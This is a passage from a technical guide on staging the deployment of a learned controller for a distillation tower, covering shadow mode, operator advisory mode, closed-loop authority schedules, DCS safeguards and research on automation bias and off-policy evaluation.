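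Keeping the operating envelope inside the validated range leaves some margin for handing control back to the PID loops. The DCS must trigger the handover itself, because a network may not detect unfamiliar conditions.

The handover also depends on correct readings, so the DCS should compare the level with the flows. If the outlet valve stays at 30% for 15 minutes with normal feed and steam, the level should rise by 7.5 points. If the reading stays flat or falls, the sensor may be wrong, the tower may be leaking, or the valve may not be at the position the DCS shows. The DCS should then sound an alarm and hand over to the PID loops, using the second level sensor. At Texas City, a similar comparison could have exposed the false reading, since the level cannot fall in a tower when feed is entering and nothing is leaving.

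## Running the controller in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a program logs the learned controller's proposals every 15 minutes while the PID loops keep control of the tower. The controller gets real readings at almost no risk to the plant, but the team never observes what effect the proposals would have had.

### Setting up the log

The learned controller's DCS account should have read-only access. A setting in the controller's own software that blocks outgoing commands is weaker protection, because an update can reset it.

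Each log entry needs the time of the readings, the readings as the network received them, the two valve positions it proposed, how long it took, the network's version number and what the PID loops did. The example in Bista's textbook also records a predicted cost for each controller's action. Those costs come from a model, so they are estimates of what would have happened.

The PID loops move the valves continuously, while the learned controller would hold each position for 15 minutes. A fair comparison sets each of the learned controller's commands against the PID loops' average position over the next 15 minutes. If the network takes its own last command as an input, the team should give it the valve's real position instead. Otherwise the network might receive an outlet valve position of 45% with tower readings taken while the valve was at 40%.

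The process engineer then reviews every large disagreement. If the two controllers differ by more than 3 points on either valve in 3% of decisions, the engineer will have about 86 cases to review in 30 days, or about three a day. Some disagreements may not be errors, since closing the tower's outlet valve and cutting the steam both raise the level. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of self-driving software, notes that scoring a system against an expert's recorded choices often penalises valid alternatives. The engineer should also check a sample of agreements, because both controllers may be relying on the same drifting sensor. Operators should not see the proposals yet, since acting on them would turn the trial into advisory mode.

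### Faults that shadow mode finds

Live signals contain faults that engineers did not think to simulate when they made the signals for virtual commissioning. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) used two years of records from the Avedøre treatment plant near Copenhagen, where 42.6% of the readings for five important quantities were missing. The paper's data from a second Danish plant, Agtrup, had no gaps. A controller that works well at one site may therefore get far worse data at the next.

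Shadow mode also exposes timing faults. Suppose a backup slows the tower's server between 2 and 3 a.m. every Sunday, which makes four proposals late each time. A 30-day run contains at least four Sundays, so at least 16 proposals would be late, more than the 14 failures the gate allows.

The team should compare every live reading with its range in the training data. If the controller was trained on feed between 15 and 30 °C and the feed arrives at 11 °C on cold nights, the network will still produce an output that looks normal. Once the team finds such a gap, it can retrain the network or add a feed temperature limit to the operating envelope.

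The log should keep each proposal as it was before the DCS limits it. If the network often outputs an outlet opening of 56% and the DCS would cut that to 50%, the network's proposals are based on a response that the limit will prevent.

All of these checks apply to one proposal at a time, so the constant-output program that could pass virtual commissioning would also pass the tower's shadow gate.

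### Proposals that nobody carries out

Suppose a faulty controller always proposes an outlet opening that would raise the level by 1 point before the next decision. That opening is only 1.3 points smaller than the one the PID loops use. In shadow mode, the PID loops hold the level at 50%, so every 15 minutes the controller reads 50% and proposes an opening that would raise it to 51%. The log shows a constant 1-point difference in level, which is too small to trigger a review.

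In closed loop, the second proposal starts from 51% and the third from 52%. The level rises from 50% to the 70% limit in 20 steps, or five hours. The envelope would prevent the breach, because the DCS would hand the valves back to the PID loops at 60%, after two and a half hours, but the controller would be useless.

A second controller has a target level of 52% and closes half the gap at each decision. When it reads 50%, it also proposes a rise of 1 point. In closed loop it would settle harmlessly just below 52%, but if the level stayed at 50%, its shadow log would be identical to the faulty controller's.

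Small variations in the real level help distinguish the two controllers. At 51.5%, the faulty controller still proposes a rise of 1 point, while the second proposes only a quarter of a point. The team should therefore plot the proposed change against the level and look for a slope. This works only for levels that the PID loops allow. If the loops keep the tower between 48% and 52%, the log doesn't show what either controller would do at 58%.

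### Evidence from self-driving cars

Researchers on self-driving cars have studied the same problem. In an open-loop test, the software proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the score often depends on how closely that path matches the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the software steers a simulated car. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) explains that each action in closed loop changes the next observation, so errors accumulate.

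Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with identical prediction errors could drive very differently. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that on the nuPlan benchmark, learned planners did best in open loop, but a rule-based planner scored highest in closed loop. The simulated traffic followed similar rules, which may have given that planner an unfair advantage. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) also reports that a rule-based method more than twenty years old beat the best learned planners in closed loop.

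Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores for the same systems in both kinds of test.

| Open-loop measure | Systems | Rank correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path | 7 | −0.36 (p = 0.43) |
| Combined score for safety, progress and comfort | 8 | 0.90 (p = 0.002) |

If distance predicted closed-loop score perfectly, their correlation would be −1, because a smaller distance is better. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop score. Seven systems are too few to rule out even a strong relationship, but these results don't support relying on distance.

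The combined score did much better, though it still misranked some systems. SafeDrive had the best collision scores of the eight and ranked third overall in open loop. It ranked fifth in closed loop, where its caution led to penalties for slow driving. Wang and colleagues suggest a "snowball effect", in which a car that drives slightly too slowly misses a green light, falls behind and eventually runs out of time. They did not test this explanation, but the effect resembles the tower's 1-point error.

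Open-loop results may be more reliable for comparing versions of one system than for comparing different systems, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models. However, *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of one driving model and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to do worse in closed loop. The paper suggests this happened because the recorded cars could not react to the software's car.

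Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a simple network could match the best open-loop scores using only the car's speed and acceleration, with no information about the road. The equivalent on the tower is a program that always proposes leaving both valves where they are. In a quiet month, its proposals would match the PID loops' outputs almost perfectly. The team should score this program too, because a learned controller's score means very little if it is no higher.

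Some quantities calculated in shadow mode carry over to closed-loop operation. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) calculated a single tuning number for robot-arm controllers in shadow mode by applying each controller to recorded demonstrations. The value was within 0.05 of the one calculated from closed-loop runs, and success rates were about equal. The robots were imitating demonstrations, so they probably met situations much like the recorded ones. This agreement may not hold for a tower controller trained to save steam, because it is meant to move the process into conditions unlike those in the records.

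### Rolling proposals forward in a simulator

The team can find the 1-point fault by starting the simulator from each logged state and letting the learned controller run the simulated tower for eight hours with the recorded feed. The faulty controller would reach 60% in every run. Simulating eight hours from each of the 2,880 decisions in a 30-day log takes about 23 hours on a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time.

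The team should also run the PID loops in the simulator, starting from the same states as the learned controller. The team knows what the PID loops did on the real tower over those eight hours, so if the simulated loops behave differently, the simulator is unreliable for that period and the team should put little trust in the learned controller's simulated result.

Even if the simulator matches the plant well while the PID loops are in control, it may still be wrong about actions the loops never take, because of the feedback-data trap. Simethy and colleagues measured such errors, using a detailed physical model of a wastewater plant in place of a real one. They tried 27 plans that supplied less air to the treatment tanks, which saves energy but can release nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. In the physical model, 17 plans broke the nitrous oxide limit, but the team's learned simulator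 had rated 15 of those 17 safe.

Simulating each plan twice, once in a single run and once in segments split where the air supply or inflow changed sharply, reduced the number of wrongly approved plans. If only the segmented run broke the limit, the software refused the plan. In a larger test, this check caught 93 of 187 wrongly approved plans and blocked 16 of 653 safe ones. When the plans lasted 24 steps instead of 16, it caught none of the 194 wrongly approved plans. Simulating a controller's proposed plans is therefore a good basis for rejecting the controller but not for approving it.

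### A shadow replay at two wastewater plants

Simethy and colleagues also tested their software in what they call shadow mode, replaying the records from Avedøre and Agtrup in time order rather than running the software live. The software approved or refused each plan before the researchers compared its decision with what the plant then recorded. This avoids the problem of unexecuted proposals only because the plants had already carried out the plans.

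The researchers compared three rules for deciding which plans to refuse. The familiarity rule refuses plans unlike those in the records. The strict rule also refuses a plan if the single and segmented simulations differ on whether it is safe. The reopening rule works like the strict one but accepts some unfamiliar plans that pass its other checks.

They scored each rule by its "regret". The word usually means how much worse a decision turned out than the best available one. Here it is a penalty for two kinds of mistake, and the published totals fit this formula:

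$$\text{regret} = w \times \text{unsafe approvals} + \text{needless refusals}$$

The weight *w* is the number of needless refusals that count as much as one unsafe approval. The counts below follow from the totals published for three values of *w*.

| Plant | Rule | Unsafe approvals | Needless refusals | Regret at *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avedøre | Familiarity | 17 | 0 | 68 |
| Avedøre | Strict | 3 | 27 | 39 |
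| Avedøre | Reopening | 3 | 27 | 39 |
| Agtrup | Familiarity | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Agtrup | Strict | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Agtrup | Reopening | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The reopening rule cut total regret by 43.6% compared with the familiarity rule, from 78 to 44. Simethy and colleagues attribute this reduction to Agtrup, but 29 of the 34 points came from Avedøre. Only the last 2 points, the difference between the strict and reopening rules, came entirely from Agtrup.

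The ranking also depends on the weight. At *w* = 2, the familiarity and strict rules tie at 40, although one made 19 unsafe approvals and the other made 3. A single regret figure would therefore be a poor acceptance criterion for the tower, where no saving may offset a breach. The team should report unsafe proposals separately and require an explanation for each. Simethy and colleagues say that their replay supports screening and decision support but does not establish a closed-loop benefit.

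### Reweighting the plant's own records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new controller would have performed, using only records of the old one. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a control rule. Like importance sampling, the method gives more weight to outcomes that followed actions the new controller would be more likely to take than the old one was.

Suppose operators set the steam by hand. In similar situations, they cut it 20% of the time and used 190 kg per tonne, and left it alone the other 80% and used 200 kg, for an average of 198 kg. A new controller would cut the steam 60% of the time. Counting each logged cut 0.6/0.2 = 3 times and each logged case without a cut 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times gives an estimate of 194 kg for the new controller.

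This works well for one decision. For a sequence of *H* decisions, the weight is a product, as *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) sets out:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

Each *π* is the probability that a controller takes the logged action *a* in situation *x*. If the ratio is 0.9 at each of the tower's 96 daily decisions, the day's weight is 0.9⁹⁶, or about 0.00004. If the ratio is 1.1, the weight is about 9,400. One day of the second kind counts as much as about 230 million of the first, so a few unusual days determine the result.

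The variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of decisions (*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, 2022). In the steam example, the average squared weight doubles at every decision, so 1,024 logged sequences of ten decisions, each lasting two and a half hours, give about as much information as one sequence recorded under the new controller. A year on the tower contains 3,504 such sequences, equivalent to about three recorded under the new controller.

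The tower's PID loops create a worse problem, because they always give the same output for the same readings and internal state. Where the learned controller would act differently, the logged outcome gets a weight of zero, and the log contains no outcome for the action the learned controller would have chosen. Off-policy evaluation requires overlap, meaning the old controller must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (2020) states this condition formally.

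*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats a log with no randomness as the extreme case of missing overlap. It avoids the problem for websites by using the randomness in what people click, but the tower has no equivalent. Doubly robust methods combine a model's prediction with a weighted correction from the log, but the correction still needs overlap.

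The team can create some overlap on purpose by having the DCS add a random move of up to 2 points to the outlet valve at each decision. The log will then contain outcomes for proposals within 2 points of the PID loops' choice. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), the way the old controller chooses its actions dramatically affects the quality of estimates from limited data. The random moves can also help correct the simulator, which is probably the better use for them on a process with 96 linked decisions a day.

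### How long to run it

If serious upsets occur independently at an average rate *λ*, the chance of meeting none in a period *T* is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

The tower averages one serious upset every two years, so *λ* is 0.5 a year. A six-month run has a 78% chance of including none. The run would have to last six years to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

A similar calculation limits what a run without failures can prove. If the controller runs for a time *T* and never fails, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

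$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If the controller runs for six months without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than six times a year on average. A controller that failed six times a year would still have a 5% chance of getting through six months without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100 years would take 300 years without a failure. In shadow mode, the result also covers only failures that can be seen in the log, such as a late or prohibited proposal, and not a level that drifts over five hours.

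Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. They also argued that engineers can't avoid the problem by running several versions of the software and assuming the versions fail independently.

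Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how well a failure-free run predicts future reliability. If engineers begin with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and the software runs for a time *t* without failing, the chance that it lasts a further time *s* is roughly *t*/(*t* + *s*). After six months without a failure, the chance of six more is therefore only about 50%, and the chance of five more years is about 9%. Earlier evidence can improve those odds, but it must come from outside the run.

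The tower's controller does not have to be that reliable, because the DCS limits, the PID loops and the safety instrumented system are there to keep a bad proposal from causing an accident. This is a strong reason to test those protections instead of extending the shadow run by years.

The 2,880 proposals in a 30-day run are also not independent tests, because neighbouring decisions share the same feed, weather and equipment. *DEPLOY-RL* leaves guarantees for plants whose successive states depend on each other to future work. On the tower, one four-hour network outage would cause 16 failures and use up the gate's whole allowance. A run of 30 calm days would reveal little about how the controller would perform on a stormy day.

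The choice of days for a shadow-mode run matters as much as their number. The run should include a change of feed, a sensor calibration and, if possible, both hot and cold weather. The team can also replay five years of archived data through the network in a few minutes. Those records should contain two or three serious upsets, although replay, like live shadow mode, doesn't carry out the network's proposals.

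### A proposed 14-day gate

Few published gates contain numbers, but *BALLAST* proposes one that does, for using its water-system security tool at new sites. The tool's model error must stay below 0.1 for seven consecutive days of a 14-day shadow phase. The tool must then make 5,000 live changes without a safety violation in another 14 days. This gate has not yet been tried.

The threshold of 0.1 looks too loose. In the developers' experiments, a model whose pump was 10% less efficient than the real one had an error of 0.089. If the gate uses the same measure, that model would pass, yet it led to a violation in 50 runs. The shadow phase also measures the error while the tool is changing nothing, so it doesn't test how well the model predicts the disturbances the tool causes.

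Fourteen days is too short for 5,000 changes at the proposed rate. In normal use the tool settled at 22.5 changes an hour, and the proposal halves that rate for the live phase. At 11.25 an hour, 14 days allow 3,780 changes, and reaching 5,000 takes about 18.5 days. A team under pressure to finish might speed up the changes, which would defeat the purpose of a cautious phase.

Five thousand changes without a violation would limit the violation rate to about 0.06% per change, but at the fastest permitted pace that could still mean 78 violations a year. The developers acknowledge this kind of uncertainty elsewhere, reporting that 50 runs without a violation are consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8% per run. The gate would be stronger if they had based the number of changes on the violation rate they wanted to rule out. Ruling out more than one violation a year at 95% confidence would take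 three years without a violation.

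## Letting operators act on the controller's advice

A controller that keeps proposing to raise the tower's level by 1 point can pass shadow mode because nobody carries out its proposals. In advisory mode, operators see each proposal and can enter it. If they do, the level rises and the controller bases its next proposal on the new level. Operators can also refuse proposals, which protects the tower from the worst ones but leaves their effects unknown.

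An operator who accepts a proposal switches the two PID loops to manual and enters the new valve positions. If the operator rejects it, the loops stay in automatic. The DCS limits and the automatic return to the PID loops must already work at this stage, because a loss of feed can take the level below its lower limit between two proposals.

According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators at ENEOS Materials adjusted two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes before the company automated the job. This was the same pace as the tower's proposals.

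### From the screen to the log

The screen should show the proposed valve positions next to the current ones, the readings behind the proposal, and the level and purity that the simulator predicts for the next hour. It also needs a countdown, so that nobody enters a proposal based on old readings. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a similar panel in a simulated formaldehyde plant control room. The panel showed the cause of a predicted failure and the steps to take, and participants who agreed had to acknowledge the advice before following it.

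Small design choices can influence operators. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of pilots choosing where to land, one version of the software marked slightly wet runways in red. It made no recommendation, but the marking still appeared to bias some pilots. The tower's screen should use red only where the DCS would.

An operator can accept a proposal, change it, refuse it or let it expire. The log should take the valve positions from the DCS, because an operator may accept an outlet opening of 46% and trim it to 43% five minutes later. For a change or refusal, the operator picks a reason from a short list and can add a sentence. With 32 proposals a shift, operators would leave most of a longer form blank.

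Companies have published little about how they run this stage. In April, Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced an advisory pilot at an Evonik plant in Singapore, focused mainly on catalyst life. Operators and engineers receive the model's advice across shifts, and Evonik will review the results before deciding on any deployment. The companies are setting performance baselines during the pilot, which works only if the baselines come from records made before operators saw the advice.

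### Sorting the refusals

Every week, the process engineer should review the advice that operators refused with an operator from another shift. Some of that advice will have been wrong, such as a proposal to cut steam when the last purity sample was already at its limit. In those cases, the team retrains the network or narrows its operating envelope.

Other refusals happen because the operator had information that wasn't among the network's inputs, for example that a maintenance crew would close a valve downstream at 2 p.m. The remedy is to add that information as an input, or to set a rule for switching the controller off during such work. The rest come from habit. An operator may keep the outlet valve above 38% because the old valve used to stick below that, even though the plant replaced it years ago.

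The operator's stated reason often won't show which it was, since "doesn't look right" could mean any of these. The engineer can compare shifts. If one team refuses 20% of proposals and the others refuse 5% with the same feed, habit is a likely cause. The engineer can also run the proposal and the operator's alternative in the simulator from the logged state. The vendor should not classify the refusals, because "habit" is a convenient label for any that nobody can explain. Unexplained refusals should count as controller errors until someone shows otherwise.

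### What the record leaves out

Operators accept the easy proposals. The table shows invented data for 42 days on the tower. A proposal is "bad" if it would take the level outside 40–60%, at which point the DCS returns the valves to the PID loops.

| Feed | Accepted | Bad proposals among those accepted | Refused | Bad proposals among those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3,520 | 1 | 80 | 5 |
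| Changing | 180 | 1 | 252 | 55 |
| Total | 3,700 | 2 | 332 | 60 |

In a real trial, the team would not know the figures in the last column, because nobody carried out those proposals. It would see only 2 bad proposals among the 3,700 that operators carried out. At that rate, the 5,760 decisions in 60 days of limited closed loop would cause about 3 returns to the PID loops, within the gate's limit of 4. But in closed loop nobody filters the proposals, and 62 of all 4,032 were bad, a rate that would cause about 89 returns.

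Operators accepted 98% of proposals when the feed was steady but only 42% when it was changing. That drop is a warning sign, so the team should report acceptance separately for each condition. The team can also run the refused proposals in the simulator, although the simulator may be less accurate when the feed is changing.

A fairer test of the advice is to hide it during one shift in five, chosen at random, and compare those shifts with the rest. Operators then can't choose which cases go into each group. The comparison measures the effect of giving operators advice, which may still differ from what the controller would achieve alone.

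Delays in entering the controller's moves also distort the record. Suppose the controller proposes opening the outlet valve from 40% to 46%, which would lower the level by 4.5 points before the next decision. If the operator enters the move six minutes late, the level falls by only 2.7 points by then. An engineer might conclude that the controller's moves are too small and retrain it to open the valve to 50%. In closed loop, with no delay, that move would lower the level by 7.5 points and overshoot the target. If operators enter only every third proposal and leave the valves alone in between, they are testing a controller that acts every 45 minutes.

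A 42-day stage has only about a 6% chance of including a serious upset. If one happens, operators will probably ignore the controller's advice and handle the upset themselves, as they should. The log will show what the controller proposed, but the team will learn no more about the effects of those proposals than it would in shadow mode.

Acting on advice can also make it impossible to tell whether the advice was right. At the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell and TotalEnergies are piloting software that warns operators of coming trouble. BIC Magazine reports that the software forecast five events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms, but does not report how many forecasts were false. If operators act on a forecast and no alarm follows, they may have prevented an event or the forecast may have been wrong.

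### Evonik Oxeno's 6% steam saving

The published case closest to the tower is a distillation process at Evonik Oxeno, which makes chemicals from four-carbon (C4) molecules. According to Chemical Processing, the company said on 9 November that it had introduced AI-based process models into live operations at Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Conventional simulations can take too long to help operators while the feed is changing, so the company ran more than a million of them in advance. It used the results in hybrid models that recommend operating conditions within seconds.

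One application separates 1-butene from a mixed C4 feed, and another joins butenes into larger molecules. In late 2024, operators of the 1-butene distillation began using a dashboard based on the models. Evonik researchers reported in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* in October that daily steam consumption then fell by an average of 6%, while the product stayed within specification. In their published method, operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything.

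The 6% comes from a before-and-after comparison. Chemical Processing's article gives neither the length of the two periods nor any correction for the amount and composition of the feed. The figure is for steam per day, so if the column had processed 6% less feed, steam use would have fallen by about 6% even if operators had ignored the dashboard. A cleaned heat exchanger could also explain part of the fall. The dashboard itself could too, since operators who see their steam use may save steam whatever the model recommends.

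The article also doesn't give the share of recommendations that operators followed. This matters because Evonik's next step is to send the models' results to the control system automatically, which would also carry out recommendations that operators now refuse. The 6% came from the models and the operators together, so it is encouraging for the dashboard but weak evidence for the automatic version.

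### When operators follow wrong advice

Operators can reject a bad proposal only if they notice that it is bad. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it, can keep them from noticing.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system and find the cause of faults such as leaking valves and broken sensors. Three groups of 14 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault, and a fourth group worked without one. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

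Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake, but as a group the 18 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. A box on the tower's screen for operators to tick after checking the readings would therefore probably do little good.

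The aid still helped on average, as aided students were right about 98% of the time over all 19 faults and unaided students about 91%. But the aided students' mistakes were concentrated where the aid was wrong. On the tower, wrong advice would probably come in unfamiliar conditions.

The experiment also bears on whether the tower's screen should have an "Accept" button that moves both valves. One version of the aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. Students using this version confirmed after 21 seconds instead of 28 and skipped more of the checks on complex faults. When they later worked without it, they controlled the system slightly worse than at the start, while the other aided groups had improved. They were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, but the loss of manual skill is a good reason to have operators enter the positions themselves, despite the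 delay.

Plant operators have years of experience that these students lacked, which probably helps but may not be enough. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these figures can't be applied to a controller that is rarely wrong.

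*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a simpler air traffic control task. Compared with working manually, participants were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

### How long the stage should last

A long advisory stage covers more kinds of feed and weather and gives operators more chances to learn where the advice is weak. However, after months of good advice, they may stop checking it. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, cite earlier work in which operators over-relied on automation because it had worked properly for a long time before its first failure.

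In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same simulated process to test the effect of experience on 88 students. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session. Half the students had also seen it make a mistake at the start.

| Experience with the aid | Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 44 |
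| 20 correct diagnoses | 5 of 44 |
| No earlier mistake | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier mistake | 2 of 44 |

The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Yet among students who had seen no mistake, trust in the aid rose over the first three half-hour blocks. Their ability to catch an error did not clearly improve, so the added trust looks more like familiarity than justified trust.

Seeing one mistake seemed to help. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen one then checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. The difference in wrong decisions is less certain than it looks, because an exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.05. Two hours in a laboratory also can't show what happens over months.

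*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes, more pessimistically, that attempts to counter the bias, including training, prompts to check and exposure to failures, have had little success. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The tower's team should therefore measure the bias in its own operators.

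The length of this stage is poor evidence that trust in the controller is justified. Extending it is worthwhile only if the extra weeks will bring a new type of feed or a different season.

The tower's gate requires operators to respond on time to 95% of proposals. Meeting it shows that they can keep up, but a team that accepted every proposal unread would also pass. Before the stage begins, the operations manager could add a rule that any controller error found among the refused proposals must be resolved.

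The manager could also require each shift team to catch 20 wrong proposals that engineers plant among good ones on the training simulator. A team that misses one in five, like the students who had never seen the aid fail, would have about a 1% chance of catching all 20. Operators check more carefully when they expect a test, so the engineers should mix the wrong proposals into ordinary training sessions without announcing which ones.

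## Giving the controller closed-loop authority

Closed-loop authority is permission for the learned controller to write valve positions to the DCS without an operator approving each one. Limits and automatic handovers in the DCS must then stop the bad proposals that operators would have refused. The team should therefore grant this authority in small amounts and be able to withdraw it within seconds.

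### Switching over

The team should practise switching back to the outlet loop before the learned controller first takes over. On a quiet day, with the learned controller disconnected, an operator puts the outlet loop in manual, lets the level drift to 45% and returns the loop to automatic. If the loop can't bring the level smoothly back to 50%, the tower has no working fallback and the trial should wait. Every shift team needs this practice because the fallback may be needed at any hour.

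The next job is to match outputs so that no valve jumps at the switch, which engineers call "bumpless transfer". A post on ISA Interchange, the International Society of Automation's blog, calls it a must for every loop. An idle PID loop still reads the level, and its integral term can keep accumulating error. If the network holds the level at 52% and the loop's setpoint is 50%, an integral gain of 0.1 per minute adds 0.2 points to the loop's output every minute, or 60 points in five hours. The loop would then open the outlet valve fully as soon as it took over. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a PID function that freezes the integral term when the output reaches its maximum or minimum, but this would not help here because the output would already be at fully open. Resetting the integral term at switch-over, as in virtual commissioning,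 solves the problem.

The first session should be on a weekday morning with steady feed, no maintenance work, and the process and control engineers in the control room throughout. Control Global's *Avoid startup surprises in control system migration* (2017) gives the example of a distillation column that operators have just moved to a new DCS. Everything looks good at first, but after 30 minutes the main loops start to cycle and soon reach their alarm limits. The tower's controller makes only two decisions in 30 minutes.

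At first the controller makes small moves on one valve. The team then increases the size of the moves, the number of valves, the operating hours and the range of conditions, one at a time. If the team adds the steam valve and doubles the size of the moves on the same day, and the level starts to cycle, the team won't know which change to undo.

### Safeguards and their live tests

*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the learned controller in Yokogawa's products runs on a separate computer that exchanges data with the DCS. The safeguards therefore belong in the DCS, because a check on the separate computer stops working if that computer fails.

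After testing the safeguards against the simulator, the team has to repeat the tests with real valves and without disturbing production. It can often do this by moving a safeguard's limit to the current process value instead of driving the process to the limit.

| Safeguard | Live test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on value | Lower the outlet valve's upper limit to 41%, then send 43% | The valve never opens beyond 41% |
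| Limit on rate of change | Send a step from 40% to 42% | The valve takes at least a minute |
| Watchdog for lost signals | Stop the controller's program. On another day, unplug its network cable | The PID loops take over within 10 seconds |
| Automatic return | Raise the handover level from 40% to 49% and let the level fall past it | The PID loops take over at 49% and keep control until an operator switches the controller back on |
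| Operator's off switch | An operator on each shift presses it without warning the engineers | The PID loops take over, even if the controller's program has stopped |
| Alarms and trips | Compare every setting with the signed list before each session | No differences |

After each test, two people should check that the limits are back at their proper values. A handover level left at 49% would cause needless returns to the PID loops, and one mistyped as 31% would leave almost no margin.

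The rate limit mainly gives people and the PID loops time to respond. It also makes the controller easier for operators to accept. According to the ISA post, they may worry about a sudden large valve movement even when it is harmless. Alarms and trips stay unchanged. If the controller sets off an alarm so often that someone proposes relaxing the alarm, the team should treat that as a fault in the controller.

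### An authority schedule for the tower

Each row of this invented schedule widens one thing. The PID loops keep control outside the stated hours and feed range.

| Step | Outlet valve | Steam valve | Hours | Feed | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38–42% | PID loop | Four-hour day sessions | Within 2% of normal | 5 sessions |
| 2 | 35–45% | PID loop | Four-hour day sessions | Within 2% | 5 sessions |
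| 3 | 35–45% | 48–52% | Four-hour day sessions | Within 2% | 10 sessions |
| 4 | 35–45% | 48–52% | Day and night | Within 2% | 14 days |
| 5 | 35–45% | 48–52% | Day and night | Within 10% | 60 days |
| 6 | 30–50% | 48–52% | Day and night | Within 10% | 14 days |
| 7 | 30–50% | 45–55% | Day and night | Within 10% | 12 months |

Only time in step 5 counts toward the 60 days of limited closed-loop operation that the gate requires, because earlier sessions include hours when the PID loops ran the tower.

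The controller is allowed wider moves before it operates under wider feed conditions, because larger feed changes require larger valve moves. If the feed rises by 10%, the outlet valve has to open to 44% to hold the level. A controller confined to 38–42% would let the level rise by 0.1 points a minute and lose control of the tower after 100 minutes, however good its decisions were.

Tight limits can also make a trial too easy to pass. With the feed 2% above normal and the outlet valve fixed at 40%, the level rises by 9.6 points in four hours. If every session in step 1 started at 50%, a program that never moved the valve could therefore stay inside the 40–60% band. To test the controller's decisions, the team should start some sessions at 45% or 55% and require the controller to bring the level within 2 points of its target in two hours. The sessions are, however, long enough to expose the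 shadow-mode fault that raises the level by 1 point at every decision.

The team should also log how often the DCS cuts back the network's commands. If it cuts back half of them, the tower's operation depends largely on the DCS limits, and the team learns little about the network from this step.

The schedule needs written abort conditions too.

| Event | Immediate action | Before the controller resumes |
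|---|---|---|
| Level outside 40–60%, feed outside the step's range, failed sensor or lost signal | The DCS returns the valves to the PID loops | The process engineer identifies the cause |
| Level swings by more than 3 points in three successive cycles | The operator switches the controller off | The team explains the cycle and goes back one step |
| Two unplanned returns with the same cause in a week | The controller stays off | The team corrects the cause and repeats the step |
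| Level outside 30–70%, or a safety shutdown acts | The plant manager withdraws the authority | The controller goes back to shadow mode, and the 60 days start again later |

### The ENEOS Materials tower

The best-known real case is a tower at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators there adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, because the plant's conventional automation could not handle changes in the weather. The fullest account is Control Global's report on a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at the 2026 user conference of Yokogawa, which supplied the controller. Yokogawa sponsored that coverage and is the source of most of the other published details.

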